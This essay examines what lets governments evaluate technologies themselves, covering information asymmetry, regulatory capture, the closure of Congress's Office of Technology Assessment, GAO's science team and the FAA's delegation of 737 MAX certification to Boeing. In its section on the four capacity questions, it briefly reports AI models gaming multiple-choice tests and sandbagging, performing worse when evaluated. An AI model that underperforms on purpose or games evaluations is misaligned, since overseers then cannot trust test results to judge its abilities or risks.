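# What Decided Whether Governments Could Test New Technologies Themselves

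## What a government needs in order to test a technology itself

In public technology evaluation, a government body examines something another party has made, such as a medicine, an aircraft or an artificial intelligence model, and judges for itself how well it works and what harm it could do. The maker has nearly always tested the product first. A drug company has run trials, and an aircraft manufacturer has flown the prototype, before any official reaches a verdict. The government therefore starts out knowing less than the maker, but it still has to advise lawmakers, decide whether to buy the product, and permit or forbid its sale.

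Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. *Market power and regulation* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' plain-language account of the work that won Jean Tirole the economics prize, describes it as one of the two main difficulties of regulating private firms. The authority lacks information about the firm's costs and the quality of what it delivers, which gives the firm a natural advantage. In 1986 Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont found a partial solution. A government that pays a monopoly to supply something, but cannot see its costs, can offer it a choice of contracts. One contract reimburses most of the costs, and another reimburses little but pays a higher price. A firm with high costs that it cannot change does best with the first, and a firm that could cut its costs does best with the second, so the firm's choice reveals which kind it is.

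A menu like that would probably do less for safety. A firm pays its own costs, but much of the harm its products do falls on other people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI companies in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They also note that developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave after training, a problem no contract could solve. A government can find some of what it wants to know in the company's files, but it can learn other things only if somebody runs a test.

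### Advising, measuring and certifying

People say that a government "tests" a technology when they mean one of three different jobs.

Advisers to lawmakers explain what a technology can do, how certain that is, and what options the legislature has. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote studies of this kind for the US Congress until 1995 and had no power over any product.

Measuring produces a number and the method behind it. In the United States this is mainly the job of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System* describes as a non-regulatory agency, founded in 1901, that serves as the national measurement institute. When a clinic takes a mammogram, for example, it knows how much radiation the patient received because a chain of calibrations connects the dose to a laboratory at NIST. NIST has begun to do something similar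 for AI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the institute would use exclusive data to grade how models perform in selected areas. CAISI, the US government's testing center inside NIST (officially CAISSI since autumn 2026), and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are newer bodies that also measure AI models, and neither licenses them for sale.

When a government certifies a technology, it grants permission. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Manufacturers' employees do part of the FAA's certification work on its behalf.

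Testing a product is separate from certifying it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, distinguishes testing a product against a requirement, deciding whether the evidence shows that the product meets it, and issuing a formal statement of that decision, which it calls an attestation. According to the primer, testing develops information and "does not include an attestation". NIST does a great deal of measurement but does not approve products for sale. The FDA does approve drugs, but it mostly relies on tests run by others. According to its *Development & Approval Process*, the company runs the trials, a team of agency physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists reviews the data, and the agency's drug center "doesn't actually test drugs itself". NIST therefore ranks above the FDA in testing but below it in power to stop a sale.

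A government that buys a technology has its own reason to test it. StandardsPortal calls this second-party testing, in which the purchaser or user checks whether the goods comply with the relevant technical standard. This gives the government a factual basis for its own purchase but does not determine whether anyone else may buy the same thing.

### Four questions about capacity

A budget or a headcount is a poor guide to whether a body can do any of these jobs. What matters is its evaluation capacity, its ability to reach a verdict of its own, and that comes down to four questions:

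1. Can the body choose what to test?
2. Can it obtain the evidence?
3. Can it check or refute the maker's result?
4. Can it report or act on what it finds?

It matters that a government can choose its own tests, because an accurate result from a narrow test can mislead. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element can't provide confidence that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully a laboratory applies it. A body that can only run the tests a maker proposes may spend years certifying parts of a product without checking whether the whole is safe.

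Governments can easily get evidence about a car because anyone can buy one that is on sale. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes how the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and shares the data with the public. An unreleased AI model exists only on machines its developer controls, and officials may not know about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a power to demand information is of little use to a regulator who does not know whom to ask. New York's law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) addresses this by requiring large developers to file a statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate one there, and to renew it every two years. California's law has no such register, so regulators must identify the developers themselves.

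Officials can check a technology by reanalyzing the maker's data or by running their own tests. FDA reviewers reanalyze company data, and the agency acknowledges that it and the company sometimes reach different conclusions from the same figures. Officials cannot build their own copies of leading AI models to test, because development costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. They can still test the finished model, but the value of the results depends on the test's design. Models find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, which inflates their scores, and in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern researchers call sandbagging. Detecting these problems takes staff who know the technology well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) contends that most governments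 struggle to build and keep that expertise at the scale AI requires. This claim supports the paper's case for a largely private system of audits, so the paper has a stake in it, but the difficulty is serious enough to check against the historical cases.

A government office that tests a technology may have the power to publish its findings without permission, or the stronger power to stop a sale. The FDA has the stronger power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, a drug "may not be sold unless it has FDA approval". An advisory office needs only the power to publish, but certification is a formality if the certifier cannot refuse approval.

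Good answers to three of the four questions do not make up for a bad answer to the fourth. Suppose a country sets up a laboratory of thirty engineers to test battery packs for electric bicycles before the packs reach the shops. The engineers choose what to study, and one winter they study what happens when a rider charges a pack in a freezing shed, which the makers' tests leave out. They have the equipment to repeat the makers' experiments, and twice they have shown a maker's figure to be wrong. They publish whatever they find. But before a new pack goes on sale, only its maker has it, and no law obliges the maker to send one to the laboratory. After an unflattering report, one company stops sending them. The laboratory can still choose, check and report as freely as before, but it cannot test that company's next battery until customers are already riding with it. The engineer drafting a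 report on a second company knows this, and may soften the report so that the company keeps sending packs.

This laboratory is dependent on industry, meaning that it cannot reach a verdict without the people, data, money or goodwill of the companies it judges. It lacks data and can get it only through the companies' goodwill. A laboratory with plenty of battery packs but no battery chemists of its own would also be dependent if it borrowed its staff from the manufacturers.

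### Independence from industry and from politicians

A testing body can depend too much on the goodwill of its political superiors, as well as on that of industry. It is independent of industry when no company can withhold what it needs to reach a verdict, and independent of its superiors when no minister, president or legislative committee can dictate the verdict, suppress it, or punish the staff who reached it.

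Designers of public bodies often give up some independence from industry to gain independence from politicians, or the reverse. A regulator funded by user fees, which the regulated companies pay for their own reviews, doesn't depend on the legislature for its whole budget every year, but it has a financial reason to keep those companies content. If the testers work in a ministry funded only by taxes, no company can cut off their salaries, but the minister can shelve their report. Political control is a current concern for CAISI. According to two former government officials quoted by ABC News in November 2026, CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, at a time when the center had stopped publishing its research.

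Tirole's work helps explain why governments still keep their testers close. He studied arrangements with three parties, such as an owner, a foreman and a worker, or a government, its regulatory authority and a firm. The authority and the firm both know more than the government does, and under a badly designed framework they may collude to hide what they know, with the authority becoming the firm's advocate. He and Laffont concluded in 1991 that a government should design the framework on the explicit assumption that its regulator might hide information. The Academy adds that even under a good framework the regulator will sometimes look like an advocate for the firm. This result comes from a model and concerns ordinary regulation more than laboratories, but it shows the dilemma governments face. If a government keeps its testers at arm's length, it is less likely to notice when they hide something,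 but keeping them close makes it easier for the government to hide their findings.

### Dependence is different from capture

A regulator that is too close to industry is usually called "captured". The idea goes back in large part to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Firms want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitutes and fixed prices from the state because they cannot get them in a market. One of his examples is the weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to the road. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound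 payload if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, and to 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think later scholars were far too quick to diagnose capture from such stories. They define capture as regulation that repeatedly serves the companies it governs at the public's expense, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. A regulation that suits an industry is not enough to show capture, since it could result from coincidence or error. Carpenter and Moss name the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's count had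 not let in any new trunk airline since 1938, as the American case that comes closest to meeting this standard, but even there they find intent and action hard to prove.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less valuable, but the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace both it and the agency. They add corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Few of Stigler's examples involve this type, but it is usually the one that critics of testing bodies have in mind.

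Dependence requires none of these things. The battery laboratory depends on the makers even if they all behave well and its published verdicts are all correct, as they may be. Capture can also occur without dependence. The railroads needed influence in Texas, but they did not need to understand trucks better than the state's legislators did. A historian can often establish dependence from statutes, budgets and staff lists, but establishing capture requires evidence of what companies intended.

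Dependence can lead to capture, though, and Hakenes and Schnabel's *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* models one way this might happen in banking. Banks look for arguments against tighter rules, and a sophisticated bank can easily produce one that the regulator does not understand. The regulator will not admit this because it has a reputation to protect, so it lets weak banks avoid the stricter treatment they needed. This requires no bribe or threat. The model proves only that the mechanism is coherent, and cases would be needed to show how often it operates. The problem it describes falls under the third of the four questions, because the regulator could not check what the bank told it.

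### Four explanations

There are four rival accounts of why some public bodies have kept the ability to judge new technologies for themselves and others have lost it. The accounts are partly compatible, since a body can lack several things at once, but they differ on which lack is decisive.

One view is that political protection matters most, because a testing body can keep speaking out only while people with power have reason to defend it, however good its work is. Another puts in-house skill first, because officials who no longer know how to do the work themselves cannot tell when a company has done it badly. A third emphasizes legal power and funding, because companies hand over evidence when the law makes a sale depend on it, and somebody has to pay the people who read it. The last is that owning the measurements matters most, because a body that builds the tests and keeps the reference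 data can judge a product even if it has no power over the company that makes it.

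## The case that political protection decides: the Office of Technology Assessment

Most testing bodies depend on money that politicians vote for every year. On the political view, a body keeps that money only while somebody with a vote needs its work. A legislator may need its figures to pass a bill, or a committee may need its experts to challenge a minister. Without that need, even an accurate, fair and cheap body can disappear the first time a majority wants to show that it is saving money. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress from 1974 to 1995, is the best evidence for this view. Representative Ron Packard, the Republican whose subcommittee wrote the bill that closed it, told the House that OTA had "done a good job".

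The political scientist Bruce Bimber gave this view its scholarly basis in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). He argues that experts' strategy depends on the structure of the institution they serve. An adviser inside the executive branch serves one president and has a strong incentive to supply arguments for what that president already wants. An office that serves dozens of congressional committees, in two chambers and under rival parties, makes an enemy whenever it takes a side, so it is safest staying neutral, as OTA did. But Bimber also judged OTA's part in policymaking less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of the other agencies that support Congress, in a passage quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019). Neutrality spared OTA most of the enemies it might have made, but it gave Congress no reason to need the office.

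### How the office worked

Congress set up OTA mainly because it had no technical advice of its own. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, quotes Senator Edward Bartlett complaining in 1963 that committees often took expert advice from the very scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if it passed. In the 1972 debate Representative Charles Mosher, a Republican, said that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies. The sponsors had also wanted early warning of the harm that new technology might do, but that aim became less prominent. Critics derided the idea as "technology harassment", and Kunkle's *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995) shows that the sponsors answered by stressing that the office would inform Congress and would not regulate anything.

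The 1972 act put OTA under a Technology Assessment Board of six senators, six representatives and the director, who had no vote. Each chamber's members were split evenly between the parties, and the chair alternated between the chambers. Requests for studies had to come from a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board. In practice, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, OTA also required the committee's senior minority member to agree, and no study began until the board had approved it. Executive departments had to give OTA information on request, and the board could issue subpoenas, though it apparently never did. But the act forbade OTA to operate laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities.

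A study typically took 18 to 24 months and cost around half a million dollars. A small team did most of the research and writing and assembled an advisory panel that included people with a stake in the answer. The panel for a 1993 study of drug companies' research spending, for instance, included company officials, economists and activists. Outside reviewers critiqued the work, and over a year OTA might draw on 2,000 outside experts. The report set out several policy options with their likely consequences and recommended none. OTA published its reports unless national security or a decision of the board prevented it. The Government Printing Office sold 48,000 copies of them in 1980 alone, according to *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a tribute by the Republican representative who led the effort to save the office.

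OTA cost little to run. Congress capped its staff at 143 from fiscal 1985 onward, and OTA supplemented them with contractors. Its appropriation grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, though adjusted for inflation it peaked in 1992. OTA produced about 750 publications for Congress, ranging from book-length assessments to workshop proceedings.

OTA was not politically neutral at first. In its early years, board members placed their own aides on the staff, and in 1977 a Republican member resigned, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had made the board a "one-man operation". Russell Peterson, who became director soon afterwards, stopped board members from placing their aides. When a senator threatened to halve the budget in response, Peterson recalled replying that he preferred half the budget with credibility to twice the budget without it. He then drew up his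 own list of subjects for OTA to study, partly on advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. The list included population growth and contraception, which infuriated Senator Orrin Hatch, and Peterson left in early 1979.

His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, ran OTA for 14 years. He kept the independent staff and largely let Congress choose the subjects. OTA thus gave up most of the first of the four parts of evaluation capacity, the choice of what to examine, and in exchange Congress left it fairly free to check claims and publish its findings.

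### Lie detectors and missile defence

OTA could refute a claim without a laboratory, as its work on the polygraph shows. In 1983 a congressional committee asked whether lie detector tests were valid. OTA's staff ran no experiments, but reviewed existing field studies and simulations. They found no scientific support for using the test to screen employees. In criminal investigations it did better than chance, but with error rates that the staff thought could be considered significant. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limits employers' use of the test. The New Atlantis credits OTA's findings with a substantial part in the law, and the Supreme Court has cited the report. Few advisory studies can be linked so clearly to a law. The magazine acknowledges that most of OTA's effects are hard to trace, partly because the office sometimes persuaded Congress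 to do nothing.

The missile defence studies mattered more to OTA's future. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from ballistic missiles. A year later OTA released a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract who later became Secretary of Defense. He examined whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could shoot down missiles in flight, and judged that such a defence was too unlikely to work as advertised to be a basis for national policy. The Pentagon and the White House objected strongly.

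Carter's paper was prepared without OTA's usual advisory panel or input from interested parties, and it presented one contractor's analysis. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited these omissions in a 1984 critique. It praised OTA's quality controls in general as careful and complete, but accused at least one of the office's divisions of putting discrediting missile defence ahead of balanced analysis. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that the three had been unsympathetic to missile defence all along. An advisory panel might have made the accusation harder to sustain, though it would not have changed the physics.

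OTA published a fuller and more equivocal report in 1985 and a third in 1988, whose classified version ran to about 900 pages. In the 1988 report, OTA's staff concluded that the system could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats in Congress used the report to argue for scaling the programme back. Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, called OTA's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former member of the House, defended OTA in 2016, saying that the technology clearly would not work as claimed and that OTA had said so.

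### How Congress closed it

A handful of conservatives tried to end OTA's funding in 1993. In November 1994, Republicans won both chambers for the first time in forty years, having promised to cut Congress's own spending. After the election, the House did not appoint its members to the Technology Assessment Board, so the senators oversaw the office alone in its last months. Houghton would have chaired the board had it survived.

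He proposed an amendment to save OTA by cutting it from 190 jobs to 140 and its budget from $22 million to $15 million, and moving what was left into the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions from within the Library of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's history states that the amendment failed, but it also quotes a Senate committee report that says the House adopted a transfer of this kind. Either way, the Senate committee opposed the move because it thought the merger would badly harm the Congressional Research Service. Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* reports that negotiators from the two chambers agreed on July 27, 1995, on a bill that ended the office's funding. OTA received $3.6 million to wind up its affairs and closed on September 29. Its staff worked to the end, and Roger Herdman, the last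 director, told Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, that they would publish 60 to 65 reports that year, compared with about 50 in a normal year.

Packard mainly argued that the office duplicated other agencies' work. He told the House that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004), which audits federal programmes, both had scientists who could do the same studies. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, and that the Congressional Research Service was busy answering members' requests. The difference in pace supports him. An employee who had worked at both places told The New Atlantis that the Congressional Research Service used to call anything that took two weeks a major project. Others suggested the National Academies, the private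 bodies of eminent scientists that advise the government, as an alternative. But their panels generally have to agree on a recommendation, and they do five times as many studies for executive agencies as for Congress.

Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that OTA's reports arrived after members had written the legislation. Herdman conceded that this sometimes happened, but said his staff testified and issued interim reports when committees asked. Former staff also argued that OTA mostly dealt with slow problems that came back to Congress year after year, which Julie Gorte called "termites in the basement." That is a fair answer for issues like nuclear waste or the cost of drugs, but it is less convincing when a committee has to vote next month.

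OTA cost about one percent of what Congress spent on itself. In 1994 it reviewed a Social Security Administration plan to buy more than $1 billion of computers, and Congress used the options in that review to save several hundred million dollars, enough to fund the office for a decade or more. Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, objected instead that OTA was an unnecessary filter between members and scientists. But members who telephone scientists have no way to tell which ones are selling something, which had been Bartlett's complaint in 1963.

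### Thrift or revenge

Hardly anyone in the 1995 debate gave OTA's alleged bias as the reason to abolish it. According to The New Atlantis, many leading Republicans believed the office was too liberal to keep funding but seldom said so in public, and resentment over missile defence lasted. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) attributes the closure to "a political grudge".

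There is real evidence of a grudge, but the timing fits it poorly. The latest report to anger Republicans was seven years old by 1995, and many members had since arrived who barely knew that OTA existed. A wish to make an example of the agency fits better. Closing OTA saved about $22 million out of a federal budget of $1.5 trillion, so the saving cannot have been the point. Abolishing an entire agency, however small, showed that the new majority would start its cuts with Congress itself, and it cut the funding of committee staff at the same time. The closure failed as a symbol. Bimber records that the press treated it either as shortsighted or as the end of a congressional perk, like subsidized haircuts.

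The promise to cut probably explains why the majority wanted an agency to close in 1995, and the old resentment probably helps explain why so few Republicans objected to closing this one. Neither would have been enough if ordinary members had needed OTA, but they did not. Gibbons summed up the position for Leary: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." The office took requests from committee chairs rather than individual members so that it would not be swamped, and after the election most of the chairs it had served were gone.

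Cato Unbound argues that OTA might have survived had it been less neutral, because one party would then have fought for it. I doubt this because OTA came closest to an early closure in 1977, when it looked like Kennedy's instrument. Had OTA sided with the Democrats, it would have had more vocal supporters in 1995, but they would have been in the minority.

### The office that Congress could not do without

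The bill that closed OTA kept the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) funded, though the two agencies were very similar. Congress created CBO in 1974, two years after the OTA act and out of the same distrust of the president's figures. Its staff also try to be useful to both parties without telling either what to do.

The CBO's work has a required place in legislative procedure that OTA's did not. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 requires the CBO to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and the rules that let a member object to a bill for breaking the budget rely on such estimates. A chair who dislikes the CBO's number still has to deal with it, whereas one who found an OTA report inconvenient or late could vote without it. Walker's complaint about slowness therefore reflects OTA's position as well as its pace, since no step in the legislative calendar required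 an OTA report.

The new majority also wanted the CBO's work. In November 1995, less than two months after OTA closed, Republicans made President Clinton accept a goal of balancing the budget within seven years, using the CBO's assumptions. The CBO's sister agencies have since come to depend on it too. GAO used the CBO's inflation figures in its 2027 budget request, on a committee's instructions (Brown, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*).

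This comparison doesn't settle whether political protection decides, because a statute protected the CBO, so the case supports the rival explanation based on legal power equally well. Defenders of the political view would answer that Congress wrote the statute and could repeal it, and that it stays in force because each party expects to want the numbers. I think that answer is right, but it means that "political protection" covers two different things. One is the goodwill of particular politicians, which OTA had and lost in one election. The other, which seems to be the only one that lasts, is a rule that makes all politicians need the agency's work.

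### Revival attempts and GAO's science team

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen the office by appropriating money and appointing a board, but it has declined to. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the office, but the final act left the money out. That year a National Academy of Public Administration panel, commissioned by Congress to examine its sources of scientific advice, chose not to evaluate reviving OTA. Panel member Michael McCord explained that for 25 years Congress had chosen not to revive it, and he doubted that support for a revived office would last.

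OTA's closure seems to have had a lasting effect on who testifies before Congress. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) studied the witnesses whom committees invite to testify. Committees that had relied on OTA have not since invited the same level of experts from research organisations, according to Political Science Now's *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*. Congress cut committee staff at the same time, so OTA's closure may be only part of the cause.

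GAO took over the work gradually. In 2002 it published a trial assessment of fingerprint and other biometric systems for border control, on a budget of up to $500,000, and by early 2020 it had published 16 assessments. Congress directed this work through the reports that accompany its spending bills and, as of 2020, had never given GAO statutory authority for it. In 2019 GAO brought its scientists together in a new team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had 49 people in 2019 and a projected 175 in 2025, including 42 with doctorates. By early 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page briefings since its founding, and it advised members of Congress directly on draft bills.

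The team's managers appear to have studied why OTA was closed. GAO often begins assessments on its own initiative, so it can serve several committees at once and choose its own subjects, which OTA mostly could not. It also reaches out to the kinds of members who had never heard of OTA. It contacts the offices of new members after each election and assigns senior officials as "ambassadors" to members who neither chair a committee nor lead the minority on one. In 2025 GAO published an assessment of the environmental and human effects of generative AI, and in April 2026 it published a paper on emerging technologies that covered neural implants, general-purpose robots and orbital debris.

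Being housed in GAO, a large audit office, exposed technology assessment to political attacks on GAO itself. In June 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half, to $415.4 million, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025). Democrats called this retribution for GAO's finding that President Trump had illegally withheld money Congress had appropriated, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). Although the dispute did not concern technology, officials feared the cut would eliminate technology assessment outright, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*, from the Center for Study of Responsive Law, an advocacy group.

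The Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the House's proposed cut, as MeriTalk reported, and GAO received $811.9 million for fiscal 2026, the same as the year before. The House committee tried again in May 2026, voting 34 to 28 for a $200 million cut, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). By November, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) described a bill that would instead give GAO nearly 6 percent more. Flat budgets have still hurt the office. Brown, GAO's acting head, told the Senate that even the increase she requested would leave it with about a tenth fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024. *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield* (Lawrence, 2026) treats the lack of a permanent head as a chance for Congress either to reassert itself or to retreat further.

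On the whole, this supports the political view. GAO does work for the chairs or senior minority members of more than 90 percent of standing committees, and about half of its work is required by law. OTA never had as many people waiting for its next report.

### Britain and Germany

Houghton's tribute lists Germany and Great Britain among the countries that copied or adapted OTA, and both their offices have outlived it by decades. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology opened in 1989 with charitable funding. Parliament later took over the cost and made the office permanent in 2001. Its best-known product is a briefing of about four pages, which an ordinary member can read before a debate. The German Bundestag founded its Office of Technology Assessment in 1990 and contracts the work to a research institute in Karlsruhe. Members from all the parliamentary groups agree on the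 subjects.

These offices complicate the lesson of the CBO, since no rule requires either parliament to wait for a report before it votes. They have survived because they cost little and members of different parties routinely use them. Or perhaps they have been lucky that no incoming majority has looked for part of parliament to abolish. Denmark's board, also on Houghton's list, lost its state funding in 2012 and had to continue as a private foundation.

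### A body without a laboratory

OTA never tested a product, and it had no equipment to lose and no secret data. Its capacity consisted of its staff and the trust that outsiders placed in them. One former employee recalled that European executives who would have turned others away gave OTA's staff their time because "OTA is different". The executives risked little by doing so, since OTA could embarrass a company but could not keep its product off the market. A regulator with that power can get evidence more easily, but companies are less likely to be candid with it.

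A regulator also has a constituency that OTA lacked. If Congress closed the agency that approves medicines but kept the rule requiring approval, drug companies would be among the first to protest. The drawback is that this protection comes from the industry under review. The political view applies most directly to bodies that advise or measure but cannot forbid anything, which today include CAISI, because closing them would not stop any sales.

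A closed laboratory would probably also be slower to replace than OTA, because its successor would need instruments and accumulated measurements as well as people. GAO more than tripled its science team in six years, largely by hiring, and the National Academies took on about fifty of OTA's former staff.

The largest gap in the argument is that it explains why an agency survives but not whether it can still judge technology. Congress can protect an agency's budget for decades while its engineers retire and manufacturers' employees take over their work.

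## The case that in-house skill decides: the FAA and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration has the protection that OTA lacked, because no American airline can put a new airliner into service until the agency certifies it. In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which had new flight-control software that the agency's certification engineers did not properly understand. Within two years, that software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

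People who think in-house skill matters most regard the 737 MAX as their best case, because nobody doubted the FAA's legal power to refuse the aircraft. They argue that the agency approved a dangerous design because Boeing's own employees did most of the checking and too few FAA engineers were able to review their work.

### Why a regulator that delegates still needs its own engineers

This view accepts delegation, the legal grant of a regulator's own tasks to someone else, which most aviation authorities practice. It holds that a regulator can safely hand out testing work only while it employs people who could do that work themselves. The regulator needs them to decide what to hand out, since someone has to sort the routine parts of an aircraft from the risky ones, and a maker in a hurry has good reason to call a part routine. It also needs them to review the paperwork. An engineer who has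 written safety assessments can tell when something is missing from one, which an official who has only filed them usually can't. Even the maker's honest employees probably work more carefully if they expect a competent outsider to redo their calculations.

An agency can also lose this kind of skill without intending to, and the loss won't show in its budget. Engineers learn to judge difficult systems by working on ordinary ones. If an agency delegates the ordinary work and keeps the difficult cases, its new recruits have nothing to learn on, and training them takes up the time of the few senior people who could handle the difficult cases. The agency then falls behind on those cases and delegates some of them too.

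Two investigations supply most of the evidence. The FAA chartered the first in June 2019, and it produced the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, led a team of 28 people from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In line with the skill view, one recommendation was that the FAA should have enough experienced engineers that a shortage of them never affects its decision to keep work in-house.

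The second is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month inquiry that collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and concluded that excessive delegation to Boeing "has eroded FAA's oversight capabilities". Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Some of the report's language is partisan, but the company emails and minutes it relies on are harder to dismiss.

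### How the signatures moved inside the company

Private people did certification work for the US government before the FAA existed. In the 1920s federal officials appointed private doctors to examine pilots, and later appointed engineers at aircraft factories to review designs. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which created the agency, let it continue the practice. Current law still allows the FAA to delegate the examination, testing and inspection required for a certificate to qualified private people.

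For decades, individuals called designated engineering representatives did much of this work. Those at Boeing drew a Boeing salary, but the FAA appointed each one by name, and each answered for the findings to an FAA engineer who worked on the same kind of system. The two could telephone each other directly. This personal link was the main safeguard against the obvious conflict of interest.

In October 2005 the FAA published the rule that created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and it finished implementing it four years later. ODA merged several older schemes for delegating to whole organisations, widened the range of tasks that companies could take on, and let more companies qualify. The FAA now approved a company's procedures and audited how well the company followed them, instead of dealing with engineers one at a time, as it had before.

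Under ODA the company holds the authority, and a unit of its employees does the work. During the MAX programme Boeing chose, paid and supervised the members of its unit. The unit's lead administrator, Beth Pasztor, was also Boeing's vice president for safety, security and compliance in its airliner division. A member with a doubt had to try to settle it within the unit before going to the FAA. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's guidelines allowed members to contact the FAA directly only to better understand a documented FAA method, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

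As early as November 2011, the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) warned that ODA had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who worked on its behalf. The office also found that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers for their new enforcement duties. Five years later, at the height of the MAX certification, Boeing surveyed its own unit. Of the members who replied, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

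The FAA keeps some of the work. Only the FAA can issue the type certificate, which approves a design. In principle, the applicant shows that the design complies with the rules, and the agency determines whether it does. ODA was meant for well-understood or low-risk designs, leaving the agency's own engineers free to examine anything safety-critical or new. In a large project, the FAA and Boeing divide the work by certification plan. Each plan sets out how Boeing will show that one part of the aircraft meets the rules. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 plans to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the starting share higher, at about 40 percent, and observes that the FAA does not seem to delegate the acceptance of such plans widely elsewhere.

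An agency can reasonably delegate review of a system once its engineers have found it ordinary, so a rising share of delegated work is not alarming in itself. The danger is that the system may change afterwards, as MCAS did.

### MCAS in numbers

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous model and mounted them in a different position, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Sensors on the sides of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle grew too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors,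 but MCAS acted on the reading of only one.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever fly. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that too. At low speed the tail's stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. The *Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the safety assessment Boeing gave the FAA had put the limit at 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. On the aircraft that entered service, MCAS could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time it activated. The stabilizer can move a little under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two activations that the pilots did not correct could move it all the way.

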